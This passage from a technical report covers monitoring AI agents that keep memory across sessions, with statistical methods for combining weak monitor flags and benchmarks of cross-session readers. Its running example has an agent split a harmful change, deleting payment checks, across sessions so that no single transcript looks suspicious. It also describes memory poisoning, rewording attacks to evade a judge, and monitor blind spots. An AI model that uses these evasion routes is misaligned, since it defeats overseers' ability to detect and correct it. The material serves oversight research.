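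Removing items one at a time can also fail when an action has more than one cause. If the agent would conclude from either of two notes that a check is redundant, removing only one changes nothing. Trying every combination of $n$ items takes up to $2^n$ tests, which is feasible for nine items (512 combinations) but not for ninety.

A cheaper method avoids rerunning the agent. *Leave-one-out attribution*, as *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines it, measures how much less likely the recorded action becomes when one item is missing from the context. For an action $y$ made up of $|y|$ tokens, a record $\tau$ of everything before it, and the same record $\tau^{(-i)}$ without item $i$, the score is

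$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tau) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tau^{(-i)}).$$

A high score means that the action depended heavily on the item. Computing the score requires access to the model's probabilities. Because the method leaves the rest of the record unchanged, deleting a note might barely change the score if the agent had already copied the note into its plan.

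A full rerun lets the agent's later steps change too. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compares runs with and without a memory from the same starting state. In the runs with the memory, the agent can see it at the first step only, at every step, or from the third step onwards. The comparison shows whether a memory changes the agent's first decision and whether the agent recovers afterwards.

To apply this to the payment case, the shop would restore the code and settings from before the second session and run the same model with and without the note. If it deletes the settlement check only when it has the note, the note is very likely the cause. That still wouldn't show whether the first session wrote the note in good faith. If the agent deletes the check either way, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the task instructions or in the model itself. (Turning memory off altogether can also help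 to detect deliberate underperformance.)

### Labels that survive the end of a session

Ahad and colleagues also tested a way to stop planted documents before they cause harm. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict what the data can influence. An existing system, FIDES, kept labels only during a session, and lost them in 101 of 110 tests when a document passed to the next session. The new version stores an "external" label with the document itself. When a later session retrieves the document, a filter removes instructions about which fields to include.

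This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks in the second session (97%), while FIDES blocked 9. Those nine attacks had caused no harm in either session. Of the other 101, this approach blocked 98 and FIDES blocked none.

The results are less encouraging when broken down by subject. In 55 demonstrations, the defense blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports. On health records, it blocked 13 of 15 attacks for two models but only 1 of 16 for the other two. The tracking worked, since the label survived in all 55 demonstrations, but even after the filter had removed the instruction, the latter two models inferred from earlier reports that patient identifiers belonged there. Ahad and colleagues add that the label can be lost when an agent writes an external document into a summary, because the summary then counts as internal.

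*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each summary the trust level of its least trusted source. The platform keeps this level as metadata that the model writing the summary can't change, and checks it before any risky action. A summary that draws partly on an outside web page couldn't authorise a payment by itself. After months of summarising, though, almost everything in the memory store may derive partly from an untrusted source. The operator would then have to review items and raise their trust level by hand, or accept an agent that can do very little on its own.

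These defenses guard against outsiders, so the payment note would have passed them. If an agent writes a misleading note as part of its own plan, provenance identifies the session to investigate, but an "internal" label offers no protection.

### Giving agents less to remember

An operator can also reduce how much there is to trace.

Giving each memory store a narrow scope limits what agents can pass to each other. Anthropic lets a session attach up to eight stores, each with its own permissions, and suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users. An agent working for one customer then can't leave a message in memory for an agent working for another. But useful lessons don't spread either. If one agent finds out why a supplier's invoices keep failing, the others have to find out for themselves unless a person copies the lesson across.

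If the payment note had expired after two weeks, the second session would not have read it. But notes about build commands would have expired too, and the agent would have had to work out the commands again. It makes sense for observations about code that is changing to expire sooner than stable preferences, but the agent or the operator would have to tell the two apart.

Anthropic recommends storing an agent's memory in small text files, which are easier to inspect than one large store. The main burden is the staff time needed to read them, and some planted documents will clearly get past reviewers. Ahad and colleagues kept only those machine-generated attack documents that human reviewers, who didn't know it was a security study, had found plausible and unworrying. Because the documents were selected this way, the study can't show how often a reviewer would catch one.

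**Isolation between instances.** Giving each instance its own memory store prevents direct coordination through memory and limits the effect of a bad note to one agent. But instances working on the same project will duplicate each other's work and may make conflicting changes. This may be too great a drawback for a team of agents meant to divide up a large job. The operator could let them share a task list with a fixed format, which leaves less room for other messages than free text does.

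### What restoring an earlier memory undoes

Once an investigator has found a bad item, they can restore the memory from before it appeared. In Anthropic's service, the operator does this by retrieving the old version and writing its content back. This corrects that item for future sessions, but it doesn't correct other notes that sessions derived from it or reverse anything the agent did. If the shop restores its notes from before the first payment session, the code will still have no payment check and the money will still be gone. Sessions that are already running may also have the bad note in their context.

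Restoring the whole store also removes the derived notes, but it discards everything useful the agents have learned since. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective repair in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their system starts from memories that somebody has already identified as faulty and follows recorded links to the claims, actions and later memories that depended on them. It keeps items that have independent support, deactivates unsupported ones and reruns only the steps needed for a correct answer.

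On 150 constructed cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, this system produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which used a language model to judge what to repair. It also preserved every harmless memory. But when the agent used the repaired store again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. One possible reason is that the system deactivates a derived memory only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or a date. A later note without such a detail, such as "payments are safe to simplify", might stay active.

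The faults in this experiment were planted or outdated facts, mix-ups between users, and summaries that had drifted from their sources. None of the agents was trying to preserve a plan. An agent trying to do so could easily keep copies that no recorded link leads to. Wang and colleagues state that their method can't infer missing links from ordinary text logs or undo irreversible effects outside the system. Somebody has to make up for those effects separately, for example by requesting a refund.

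Removing bad information from an agent's memory erases much less of the rest when each summary covers only a few turns. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test on ten long conversations in which researchers deleted 1% of the turns along with every memory derived from them. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, this erased 73.0% of the derived memories and cut its score on questions about the conversations from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score, which was higher to begin with, fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

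Recording the provenance of each memory item works better than scanning the store for suspicious text. *memorywire* (2026) tested ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 planted items, using a score that is zero both for doing nothing and for wiping everything. Provenance on each item helped recovery most. Content detectors scored 0.036, because the planted items were plausible false statements with no obvious signs of an attack. The same team designed both the memory format and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

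### What a joined record reveals about users

A company that links sessions to monitor its agents also learns more about the people who use them. Azarafrooz describes attackers who work out an organisation's structure from hundreds of harmless questions, and the company could piece together facts about a user in much the same way. One session might concern a clinic's opening hours, another a change to an insurance policy and a third a letter to an employer about time off. Together they may reveal an illness that the user never mentioned.

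*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. It notes that an agent's reasoning and browser history can help explain an incident but are too sensitive for public databases. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement starts in December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao also points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

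An operator can reduce the intrusion by storing the records of which sessions read which notes separately from the text. To find every session that read the payment note, a monitor needs session numbers, times and the note's identifier, but no conversations. Staff could work with pseudonymized records and open the text only after an alarm, with a second person's approval and a log of their access. Anthropic's redaction feature supports part of this because it deletes the content of an old memory version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The records are still personal data, and a list of the sessions that opened a file called "divorce" reveals a good deal even without the text.

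A monitor can protect users' privacy further by reporting only aggregates. It might report that agents disabled tests in 3% of sessions this week, up from 1% last week, without showing anyone a transcript. This works fairly well when the groups are large, but a count for a memory store with three users may identify one of them. Aggregates also limit what an investigator can do. A rising rate can justify an investigation, but to rerun a session without one of its memories, the investigator needs the full text of that session and of everything it read.

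Retention periods therefore determine which questions an overseer can still answer. If the shop deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps the links for a year, after six months it could still discover that both payment sessions used the same note, but it could no longer test whether the note caused the second deletion. The shop could keep transcripts longer for sessions that changed payment code or other critical systems, and delete the rest after 30 days. This would expose far fewer conversations than keeping every transcript longer, provided the shop can tell in advance which systems are critical.

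## Adding up weak evidence from many sessions

If the shop's records show which sessions belong to which agent, and a per-transcript monitor has already scored every session, the next step that takes the least work is to add up each agent's scores without rereading the transcripts. Whether this works depends mostly on arithmetic, which is less favorable to the overseer than it first appears.

The flag rates below are invented unless a source is named. The experiments cover network attackers, AI judges marking test cases, and agents that fail at honest tasks, but none tracks an agent with a hostile plan over many sessions.

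### Fifty chances to catch the agent

An agent that spreads its misbehavior over many sessions gives the overseer many chances to notice. Suppose a monitor has only a 2% chance of flagging each misbehaving session, and these chances are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of 50 sessions is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

If the agent could have done the same harm in one session at a 50% risk of detection, it would have been better off doing so. Splitting the work across 50 sessions helps the agent only if the risk per session falls below about 1.4%.

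This calculation leaves out the honest agents. If the monitor also flags 1% of honest sessions, the chance that it flags an honest agent at least once in 50 sessions is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. An overseer who investigates every flagged agent will investigate many innocent ones. Requiring three flags cuts false alarms to 1.4% of honest agents, but it also cuts recall from 64% to 8%. With a monitor this weak, no cutoff works well after 50 sessions.

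### Misses that go together

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. If a monitor overlooks a certain kind of deletion in one session, it will probably overlook the same kind in the next. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the monitor's verdicts on any two of the agent's sessions, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one verdict. The average of $n$ verdicts then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr],$$

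which is what the overseer would get from a smaller number of independent verdicts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

For 50 sessions and $\rho = 0.2$, the effective number of independent sessions is $50/10.8$, or about 4.6. More sessions would barely help, because this number cannot exceed $1/\rho = 5$. If each session has a 2% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is about 9%, compared with 64% if all 50 sessions were independent.

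The 9% is only a rough guide. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, the formula describes what happens when errors are averaged. The chance that every look misses is a different quantity, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen that pairwise correlations don't determine it. Two invented monitors illustrate this. Both flag 2% of misbehaving sessions on average, with a correlation of 0.2:

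- The first is blind to 91% of plans and flags about 22% of the sessions in the rest. It has a 9% chance of flagging at least one of 50 sessions.
- The second gives all 50 sessions the same verdict for one plan in five, and independent verdicts for the others. Its chance is 51%.

An overseer who knows only the average and the correlation can't tell which of these monitors they have.

Running the same model again as a second monitor on the same transcript does almost nothing to cover the first one's blind spot, since *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model are nearly identical. Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about what one sentence implies about another. The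 average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The overlap in errors may also grow as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors.

Adding a different kind of monitor seems to help more than adding another similar one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared AI judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules on 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions missed 5.2% together, whereas they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence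 predicts. However, nobody was adapting the actions to get past the rules, and the rules missed over half the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar set. Yang also found that an update to the rules cut their miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed, so a monitor's miss rate on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other monitors.

These correlations are all between monitors judging the same item. An overseer would have to separately measure the $\rho$ that matters here, which is the correlation between verdicts on one agent's successive sessions.

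### Weighing flags with Wald's test

Setting correlation aside for a moment, there is a better way to combine flags than picking a cutoff. Let $q_0$ be the share of honest sessions that the monitor flags and $q_1$ the share of misbehaving ones. If verdicts are independent, the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its verdicts. Dividing its probability for a misbehaving agent by its probability for an honest one gives the likelihood ratio, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. After $n$ sessions with $k$ flags, the sum is

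$$L_n = k\,\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (n-k)\,\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q_0 = 5\%$ and $q_1 = 20\%$, each flagged session adds 1.39 and each unflagged session subtracts 0.17, so about eight unflagged sessions cancel out one flagged session.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out how to decide while the evidence is still coming in. Let $\alpha$ be the target false alarm rate and $\beta$ the target miss rate, both over the whole test. After every session, the overseer compares $L_n$ with two thresholds:

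$$a = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

The overseer raises an alarm if the sum reaches $a$, clears the agent if it falls to $b$, and otherwise waits for another session. The upper threshold is set this way because a misbehaving agent is at least $e^a$ times as likely as an honest one to produce any given record that ends in an alarm. Adding up the probabilities of all such records gives $1 - \beta \ge e^a \alpha$. The same reasoning in reverse gives $b$. These thresholds meet both targets only approximately, since the sum moves in jumps and usually ends a little beyond the threshold.

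For $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the thresholds are $\ln 900 \approx 6.80$ and about $-2.30$. The expected length of the test depends on how fast the sum climbs when the agent is misbehaving. Its average change per session is

$$D = q_1\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} + (1-q_1)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

By another result of Wald's, the expected final sum equals $D$ times the expected number of sessions $N$. The sum ends near $a$ with probability $1-\beta$ and near $b$ with probability $\beta$, so

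$$E[N] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\,a + \beta\, b}{D} = \frac{5.89}{D}.$$

With 5% of honest sessions flagged, the results are:

| Misbehaving sessions flagged | $D$ | Expected sessions, misbehaving agent | Expected sessions, honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0207 | 285 | 137 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 42 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 7 | 5 |

The third column counts sessions until the test ends, including the one time in ten that the overseer wrongly clears the agent. These figures ignore how far the sum overshoots the threshold. The overshoot hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row one flag adds 2.3 to the sum, so an exact calculation gives between eight and nine sessions instead of seven.

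Raising the flag rate from 10% to 20% makes the test almost seven times shorter, so improving the monitor is usually a better use of money than waiting. The monitor in the opening example, which flags 2% of misbehaving sessions and 1% of honest ones, would need about 1,500 sessions.

Wald's method worked very quickly in network security. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used it to detect remote computers that were probing a network for weak points, and their test needed only four or five connection attempts. But each attempt was strong evidence, because attackers don't know which addresses are in use and often try inactive ones. At one of the two sites studied, about 99.5% of the known bad computers had contacted only inactive addresses. Nobody has found an equally clear sign of a dishonest coding session.

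The overseer also has to choose $q_1$ without having seen the misbehavior. Suppose they set it to 20% and the monitor flags only 10% of the bad agent's sessions. That is twice the rate for an honest agent, but the overseer will probably clear the bad agent, because with this $q_1$ the sum falls on average whenever the flag rate is below about 11%. It is safer to set $q_1$ for the weakest signal worth catching, or to run several tests with different values of $q_1$ and divide the allowed false alarms among them.

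### Misbehavior that starts midway

Wald's test assumes that an agent was either honest or misbehaving throughout. An agent might instead work honestly for 200 sessions and then start misbehaving, perhaps because of a note it read. With flag rates of 5% and 20%, the overseer would typically have cleared it after about 24 sessions and stopped looking. Removing the lower threshold doesn't solve this, because after 200 honest sessions the sum would be around $-19$ and would take about 180 bad sessions to reach the alarm threshold.

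CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. If $Z_t$ is the amount that session $t$ adds or subtracts, the rule is

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. A long honest history then earns the agent no credit. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, $S_t$ equals the largest sum over all possible starting points, so the overseer doesn't need to know when the change happened. With $h = 6.8$, the alarm in this example comes about 49 bad sessions after the change, instead of 180.

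Page introduced the method in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Lorden's 1971 proof that the method's worst-case detection delay approaches the best any method can achieve as the overseer requires false alarms to be rarer. *SafeDream* (2026) already applies the method to language models on a smaller scale, adding up weak risk scores over the turns of one conversation in which a human attacker gradually leads the model astray. The formula doesn't require the scores to come from one session.

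CUSUM's drawback is that it never clears an agent, and it will eventually raise a false alarm on every honest one. The relevant measure is therefore the average number of sessions before a false alarm, which is at least $e^h$ if the model of honest behavior is right. For $h = 6.8$ that is 900 sessions. A company with 10,000 agents that each run one session a day could average as many as 11 false alarms a day. To keep the average below one a week, it would have to raise $h$ to about 11.2, which would increase the expected detection delay from 49 sessions to 80.

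### Honest agents that look suspicious

So far, every honest agent has had the same 5% flag rate, but some honest work gets flagged more often because it looks unusual. Suppose a tenth of the honest agents do security work, and the monitor flags 20% of their sessions and 3.3% of everyone else's. The average is still 5%, but a test designed to catch a 20% flag rate will raise an alarm on about nine in ten of the security agents. The false alarm rate across all honest agents is then about 9% instead of the intended 0.1%.

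When an honest agent's sessions are correlated, false flags are concentrated on fewer agents, so an overseer who reacts to any single flag will wrongly suspect fewer of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulation of six related tests, in which at least one gave a false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26.5% if the tests had been independent. But an overseer who adds up flags will treat repeated flags on one agent as strong evidence, even if they all have the same innocent cause. Comparing each agent with others that do similar work would remove much of this error, although some groups will be too small for a reliable baseline.

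The baseline can also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the prompts, the model, its tools and the rules for refusals can all change after deployment. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents with memory that learned from one another in a changing environment. A monitor with a fixed baseline soon flagged this ordinary learning as a fault. Updating the baseline as the agents changed stopped most of the false alarms, but it also allowed an agent programmed to turn bad to do so unnoticed if it changed gradually enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. It is a particular problem for agents with persistent memory, because that memory is meant to change how they work.

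One way to handle both problems is to learn from real records how scores behave over time, without assuming that they are independent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this to detect agents that are about to fail at a task. It estimates the likelihood ratio from all the scores so far, using a small set of records with known outcomes. It then finds the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, and sets the threshold near the top of those values. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest ratio, checking after every step doesn't inflate the false alarm rate. In tests on six datasets, the method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives and detected more failures.

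These were single runs, though, and the agents were making honest mistakes. To use the method across sessions, an overseer would need whole agent histories as examples. Sadhuka and colleagues' formula requires $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 3,000, histories known to be honest for a false alarm rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only while new histories resemble those examples.

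### Ten false alarms for one bad agent

Even a test that meets its targets can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is misbehaving, and the test has a 0.1% false alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a bad agent. For every 10,000 agents, the overseer will get about ten false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones, so only about 8% of the alarms will be correct.

Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system.

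If sessions really are independent, the overseer can fix this with only about 40% more sessions. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate has to fall to about one in 11,000. Since the threshold depends on the logarithm of that rate, it rises only from 6.8 to 9.2. A monitor that flags 20% of misbehaving sessions then needs 58 sessions on average instead of 42, and one that flags 10% needs 390 instead of 285. In practice, honest jobs that look odd will probably keep the false alarm rate well above one in 11,000, and more sessions of the same odd job won't lower it.

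An alarm that is right 8% of the time can still be useful if the response is modest. It would be wrong to shut down eleven agents to stop one, but reasonable to have someone spend an hour checking each. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a middle course for human intruders, in which the defender waits for further signals before acting. Whether an overseer can safely wait depends on how much harm the agent could do in the meantime.

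### Searching for the sessions that belong together

The tests above require a list of sessions to combine evidence from. If two agents are working together, or one plan runs through several projects, the overseer first has to find out which sessions belong on that list.

Among 1,000 sessions there are

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

pairs. A method that wrongly links just 0.1% of unrelated pairs would report about 500 false links. At the roughly 4 cents per judgment that Apollo Research reported for a cheap pair of models, judging every pair would cost some $22,000, compared with $44 for judging each session once, and the real cost would be higher because each judgment covers two transcripts. If the plan needs three sessions, there are 166 million combinations to consider.

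Records of which sessions read which notes reduce the number of false links. Suppose the 1,000 sessions used 100 notes, and ten sessions read each note. Only 4,500 pairs of sessions would share a note, so the same error rate would give four or five false links instead of 500. An overseer who compared only those pairs would still miss any connection that the records don't show.

Choosing the groups before looking at the flags is also important. With a 5% false positive rate, 1,000 honest sessions will include about 50 flagged ones. Picking ten of those and adding up their scores gives 13.9, twice the alarm threshold, which would raise a false alarm.

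Groups that are too broad cause the opposite problem. Jung and colleagues had to decide whether probes from neighboring addresses belonged to one attacker. They treated each address separately, and so gave up on detecting attacks spread over several. An overseer of agents might instead pool all sessions that share a store. If a tenth of those sessions belong to a bad agent, and the monitor flags 20% of them and 5% of the rest, the flag rate for the whole store rises only from 5% to 6.5%. Detecting that increase takes about 2,700 sessions, including 270 from the bad agent. Testing that agent by itself would take only 42 of its sessions.

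### A per-session guarantee over many sessions

Some developers may be able to show that a monitor rarely lets a harmful session through. Let $H_i$ be the event that session $i$ does harm and the monitor misses it, and suppose the developer has proved that its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ for every session. Over $n$ sessions,

$$P(H_1 \text{ or } H_2 \text{ or} \cdots \text{or } H_n) \;\le\; n\varepsilon.$$

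This bound holds even if misses are correlated, but it weakens quickly as sessions are added. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the bound is 5% for 50 sessions and 100% for 1,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is an average loss in dollars instead of a probability, the total remains meaningful, but it still grows with every session.

The developer could in principle make $\varepsilon$ smaller, but keeping the bound at 1% over 1,000 sessions requires an $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 realistic test sessions with no missed harm. A developer could more easily limit $n$, for example by wiping an agent's memory and reviewing its work after every 50 sessions. This gives a person a chance to catch what the monitor missed before more harm builds up, though the bound still counts past sessions.

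The more basic problem is that the events $H_i$ cover only harm done within a session. In the payment case, neither session is harmful when judged by its own transcript, so both satisfy the guarantee even with $\varepsilon = 0$, and the shop still loses its money. To cover such cases, a developer has to add a separate term for harm from combinations of sessions, which testing single sessions cannot measure. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes the same point about systems built from many AI components. Safety arguments are much easier to make for one component than for a large collection, and developers must separately estimate the chance that interactions between components lead to an unacceptable outcome.

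### When each transcript looks exactly like honest work

Waiting for more sessions helps only if the monitor flags misbehaving sessions at least slightly more often than honest ones. A simplified version of the payment case shows how this condition can fail. One session tidies the checkout code and another tidies the settlement code, and each piece of code contains a payment check. Honest agents always delete exactly one of the two checks, and it is equally likely to be either. A misbehaving agent deletes both checks half the time and neither the other half, so each check is deleted as often as it would be by honest agents.

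| Checks deleted | Honest agents | Agent with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout only | 50% | 0% |
| Settlement only | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 50% |

Either way, the agent has a 50% chance of deleting the check in each session, and it gives the same explanation whenever it does. A single transcript therefore looks the same whether or not the agent is honest, so by Xu's limit a monitor that reads only one transcript can do no better than chance.

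The likelihood ratio shows where the evidence has gone. For two transcripts $x$ and $y$, with $P_1$ the probabilities for the agent with a plan and $P_0$ those for honest agents,

$$\ln\frac{P_1(x,y)}{P_0(x,y)} = \ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} + \ln\frac{P_1(y)}{P_0(y)} + \ln\frac{P_1(x,y)\,P_0(x)\,P_0(y)}{P_0(x,y)\,P_1(x)\,P_1(y)}.$$

Wald's test and CUSUM add up terms like the first two. Here both terms are $\ln 1 = 0$, so their sum would still be zero after 5,000 such pairs. All the evidence is in the third term, which depends on the two transcripts together. If both checks have been deleted, that term is infinite, because honest agents never delete both.

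Adding up something other than suspicion could work. For example, the overseer could count deleted payment checks, and a total of two would mean that none are left. But someone would have to know in advance to count payment checks, which amounts to having a rule that every payment must pass at least one check. Without such a rule, a monitor has to compare the contents of the two transcripts.

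## Reading related sessions together

Comparing two transcripts can work well if the monitor has the right two and knows what to look for. Xu built pairs of agent transcripts in which neither contains any evidence by itself, as in the simplified payment case, and asked language models to pick out the violations. The models scored 49.8% when given one transcript of 16 turns, which is no better than guessing. They scored 55.9% when given both transcripts, and 86.3% when also given a statement of the rule.

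An overseer seldom starts with the right two transcripts. Sometimes they know which sessions are related, perhaps because all of them changed the shop's code. They then have to decide how much of that history the monitor should read. In heavy traffic from many users, they have to find the related sessions first.

The evidence on both problems comes from staged attacks. In some tests, researchers inserted a dangerous action into a coding agent's record. In others, simulated people split a forbidden task across many sessions. No test involved an agent that formed a hostile plan on its own.

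### Longer histories, more missed actions

The simplest approach is to join all the related transcripts in order and have one model read the result. A context window of a million tokens leaves room for this, but the model may still overlook things in a long text. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models got worse even at simple tasks as their input grew.

Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* tested whether monitors have the same problem. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work to the start of transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. For example, a monitor that normally misses 2% of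 such actions (an invented figure) would miss between 4% and 60%.

The monitors also did worst when the action was in the middle of the record. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a monitor that answered without reasoning first. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt to keep false positives below 2% on clean transcripts but didn't measure the rate precisely, so comparisons between lengths are more reliable than comparisons between models.

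Longer reasoning usually raised the monitor's recall. Reminding it after every tool call to keep looking for dangerous actions helped it find obvious ones, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens of ordinary work on either side. Training was less promising. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted attacks made it much better at finding very similar attacks, but produced no statistically significant improvement on the firewall cases.

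Running the monitor at several points in the record also helped, because each dangerous action was then close to the end of at least one reading. But a monitor that reads from the beginning up to each of $m$ evenly spaced points reads $(m+1)/2$ times the length of the record in total, so eight readings of an 800,000-token record come to 3.6 million tokens.

These tests imitate one long session, but joining twenty sessions of 40,000 tokens each would produce a record just as long. The joined record might well be harder to judge, because each dangerous action in the tests took up only one short passage. Martin and Roger warn that an attack spread over the whole record could be harder to detect.

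Length may not be the main cause, however. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well models look up a value in texts of 512 to 32,000 tokens. At each length, the surrounding text was either neutral or contained statements in the same format as the answer. Most of the decline in performance came from statements that gave a different value for the same item, and a single one multiplied the loss by 9 to 110.

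If the same is true of monitoring, joined histories will be especially hard to monitor because they describe things that change. In the payment example, the shop's notes describe two payment checks, but the agent removes one in the first session and refers to it in the second as though it were still there. Deleting outdated statements would leave the monitor with fewer conflicting values, but it would also remove the evidence of what the agent had read in the second session. It seems better to keep these statements and mark each with its date and the change that made it outdated.

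The effect of length also varies between models. Xu lengthened the paired transcripts from 2 turns to 64 and gave seven models both transcripts and the rule. Two of the models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. An overseer should therefore test the monitor they intend to use on transcripts as long as those it will have to read.

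### Three readers, the same attacks

Azarafrooz's benchmark compares three ways of reading the same sessions. The agents' roles and prohibitions define what counts as a violation. The benchmark has two versions, or splits, of 54 scenarios each: 26 attacks, 14 of ordinary honest work, and 14 of honest work that resembles an attack. An attack scenario averages about 24 sessions, and only about four of its messages belong to the attack.

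The first split contains the attacks as the benchmark's software generated them. In the second, called the cross-session split, a model reworded the sessions that a monitor had flagged but kept the file names, addresses and tool names that connect the sessions. Both splits contain the same honest scenarios.

All three readers use Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The session-bound judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any one session breaks the role's rules.
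- The full-log reader gets every user message from every session, in chronological order, in one prompt.
- The 50-fragment reader gets no more than 50 messages, which a separate program has selected.

| Reader | Attacks caught, first split | Attacks caught, cross-session split | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-bound judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
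| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-fragment reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The selection program looks for messages that are unusual for the agent's role. A language model first writes sample sentences that comply with the role's rules and others that break them. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program calculates the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the compliant ones. It then scores each new message, with vector $x$, by its distance from that average:

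$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The program keeps a message if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold that 90% of the compliant samples fall below. If it keeps more than 50, it merges similar ones. The model that gives the verdict receives the original text of the remaining messages, with the most unusual first.

### Why the first two lost about half their recall

The judge caught 26 attacks before the sessions were reworded and 14 after. This drop is partly expected, because the rewording model was set up to evade this same judge. Of the 113 sessions the judge had flagged, 90 went unflagged after rewording.

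The full-log reader's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative, because nobody had optimised the wording against it. Azarafrooz attributes the drop to both readers being the same model reading the same kind of text. The reworded sessions presented their requests as authorised work, and both readers treated them that way. The names and addresses that connected the sessions were still in the log, but they weren't enough to change the verdict.

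The other cause was dilution. In six scenarios of the cross-session split, the judge still found a session that broke the rules by itself, but the full-log reader cleared the scenario even though the log included that session. A few odd requests among 20 to 40 sessions of apparently authorised work look like routine noise. The longest log took up only 15% of the context window, so a full window can't explain these misses.

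The full-log reader caught 5 of the 12 attacks that the judge missed. In all 5, the attack's structure was still visible across sessions despite the rewording. Running both readers would catch 19 attacks, as many as the 50-fragment reader alone, but would also raise false alarms on at least 9 of the 14 honest scenarios that resemble attacks.

The judge's false alarms add up across sessions, because one mistaken flag is enough to flag the whole scenario. It flagged 3 of 14 ordinary scenarios, which corresponds to a false positive rate of only a little over 1% per session if errors are independent. The full-log reader flagged no ordinary scenarios, but it flagged half of those in which a string of routine approvals or a divided instruction only resembled an attack. This is a serious weakness for overseeing coding agents, because repeated approvals and divided work are common in honest projects.

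### What the selection contributed

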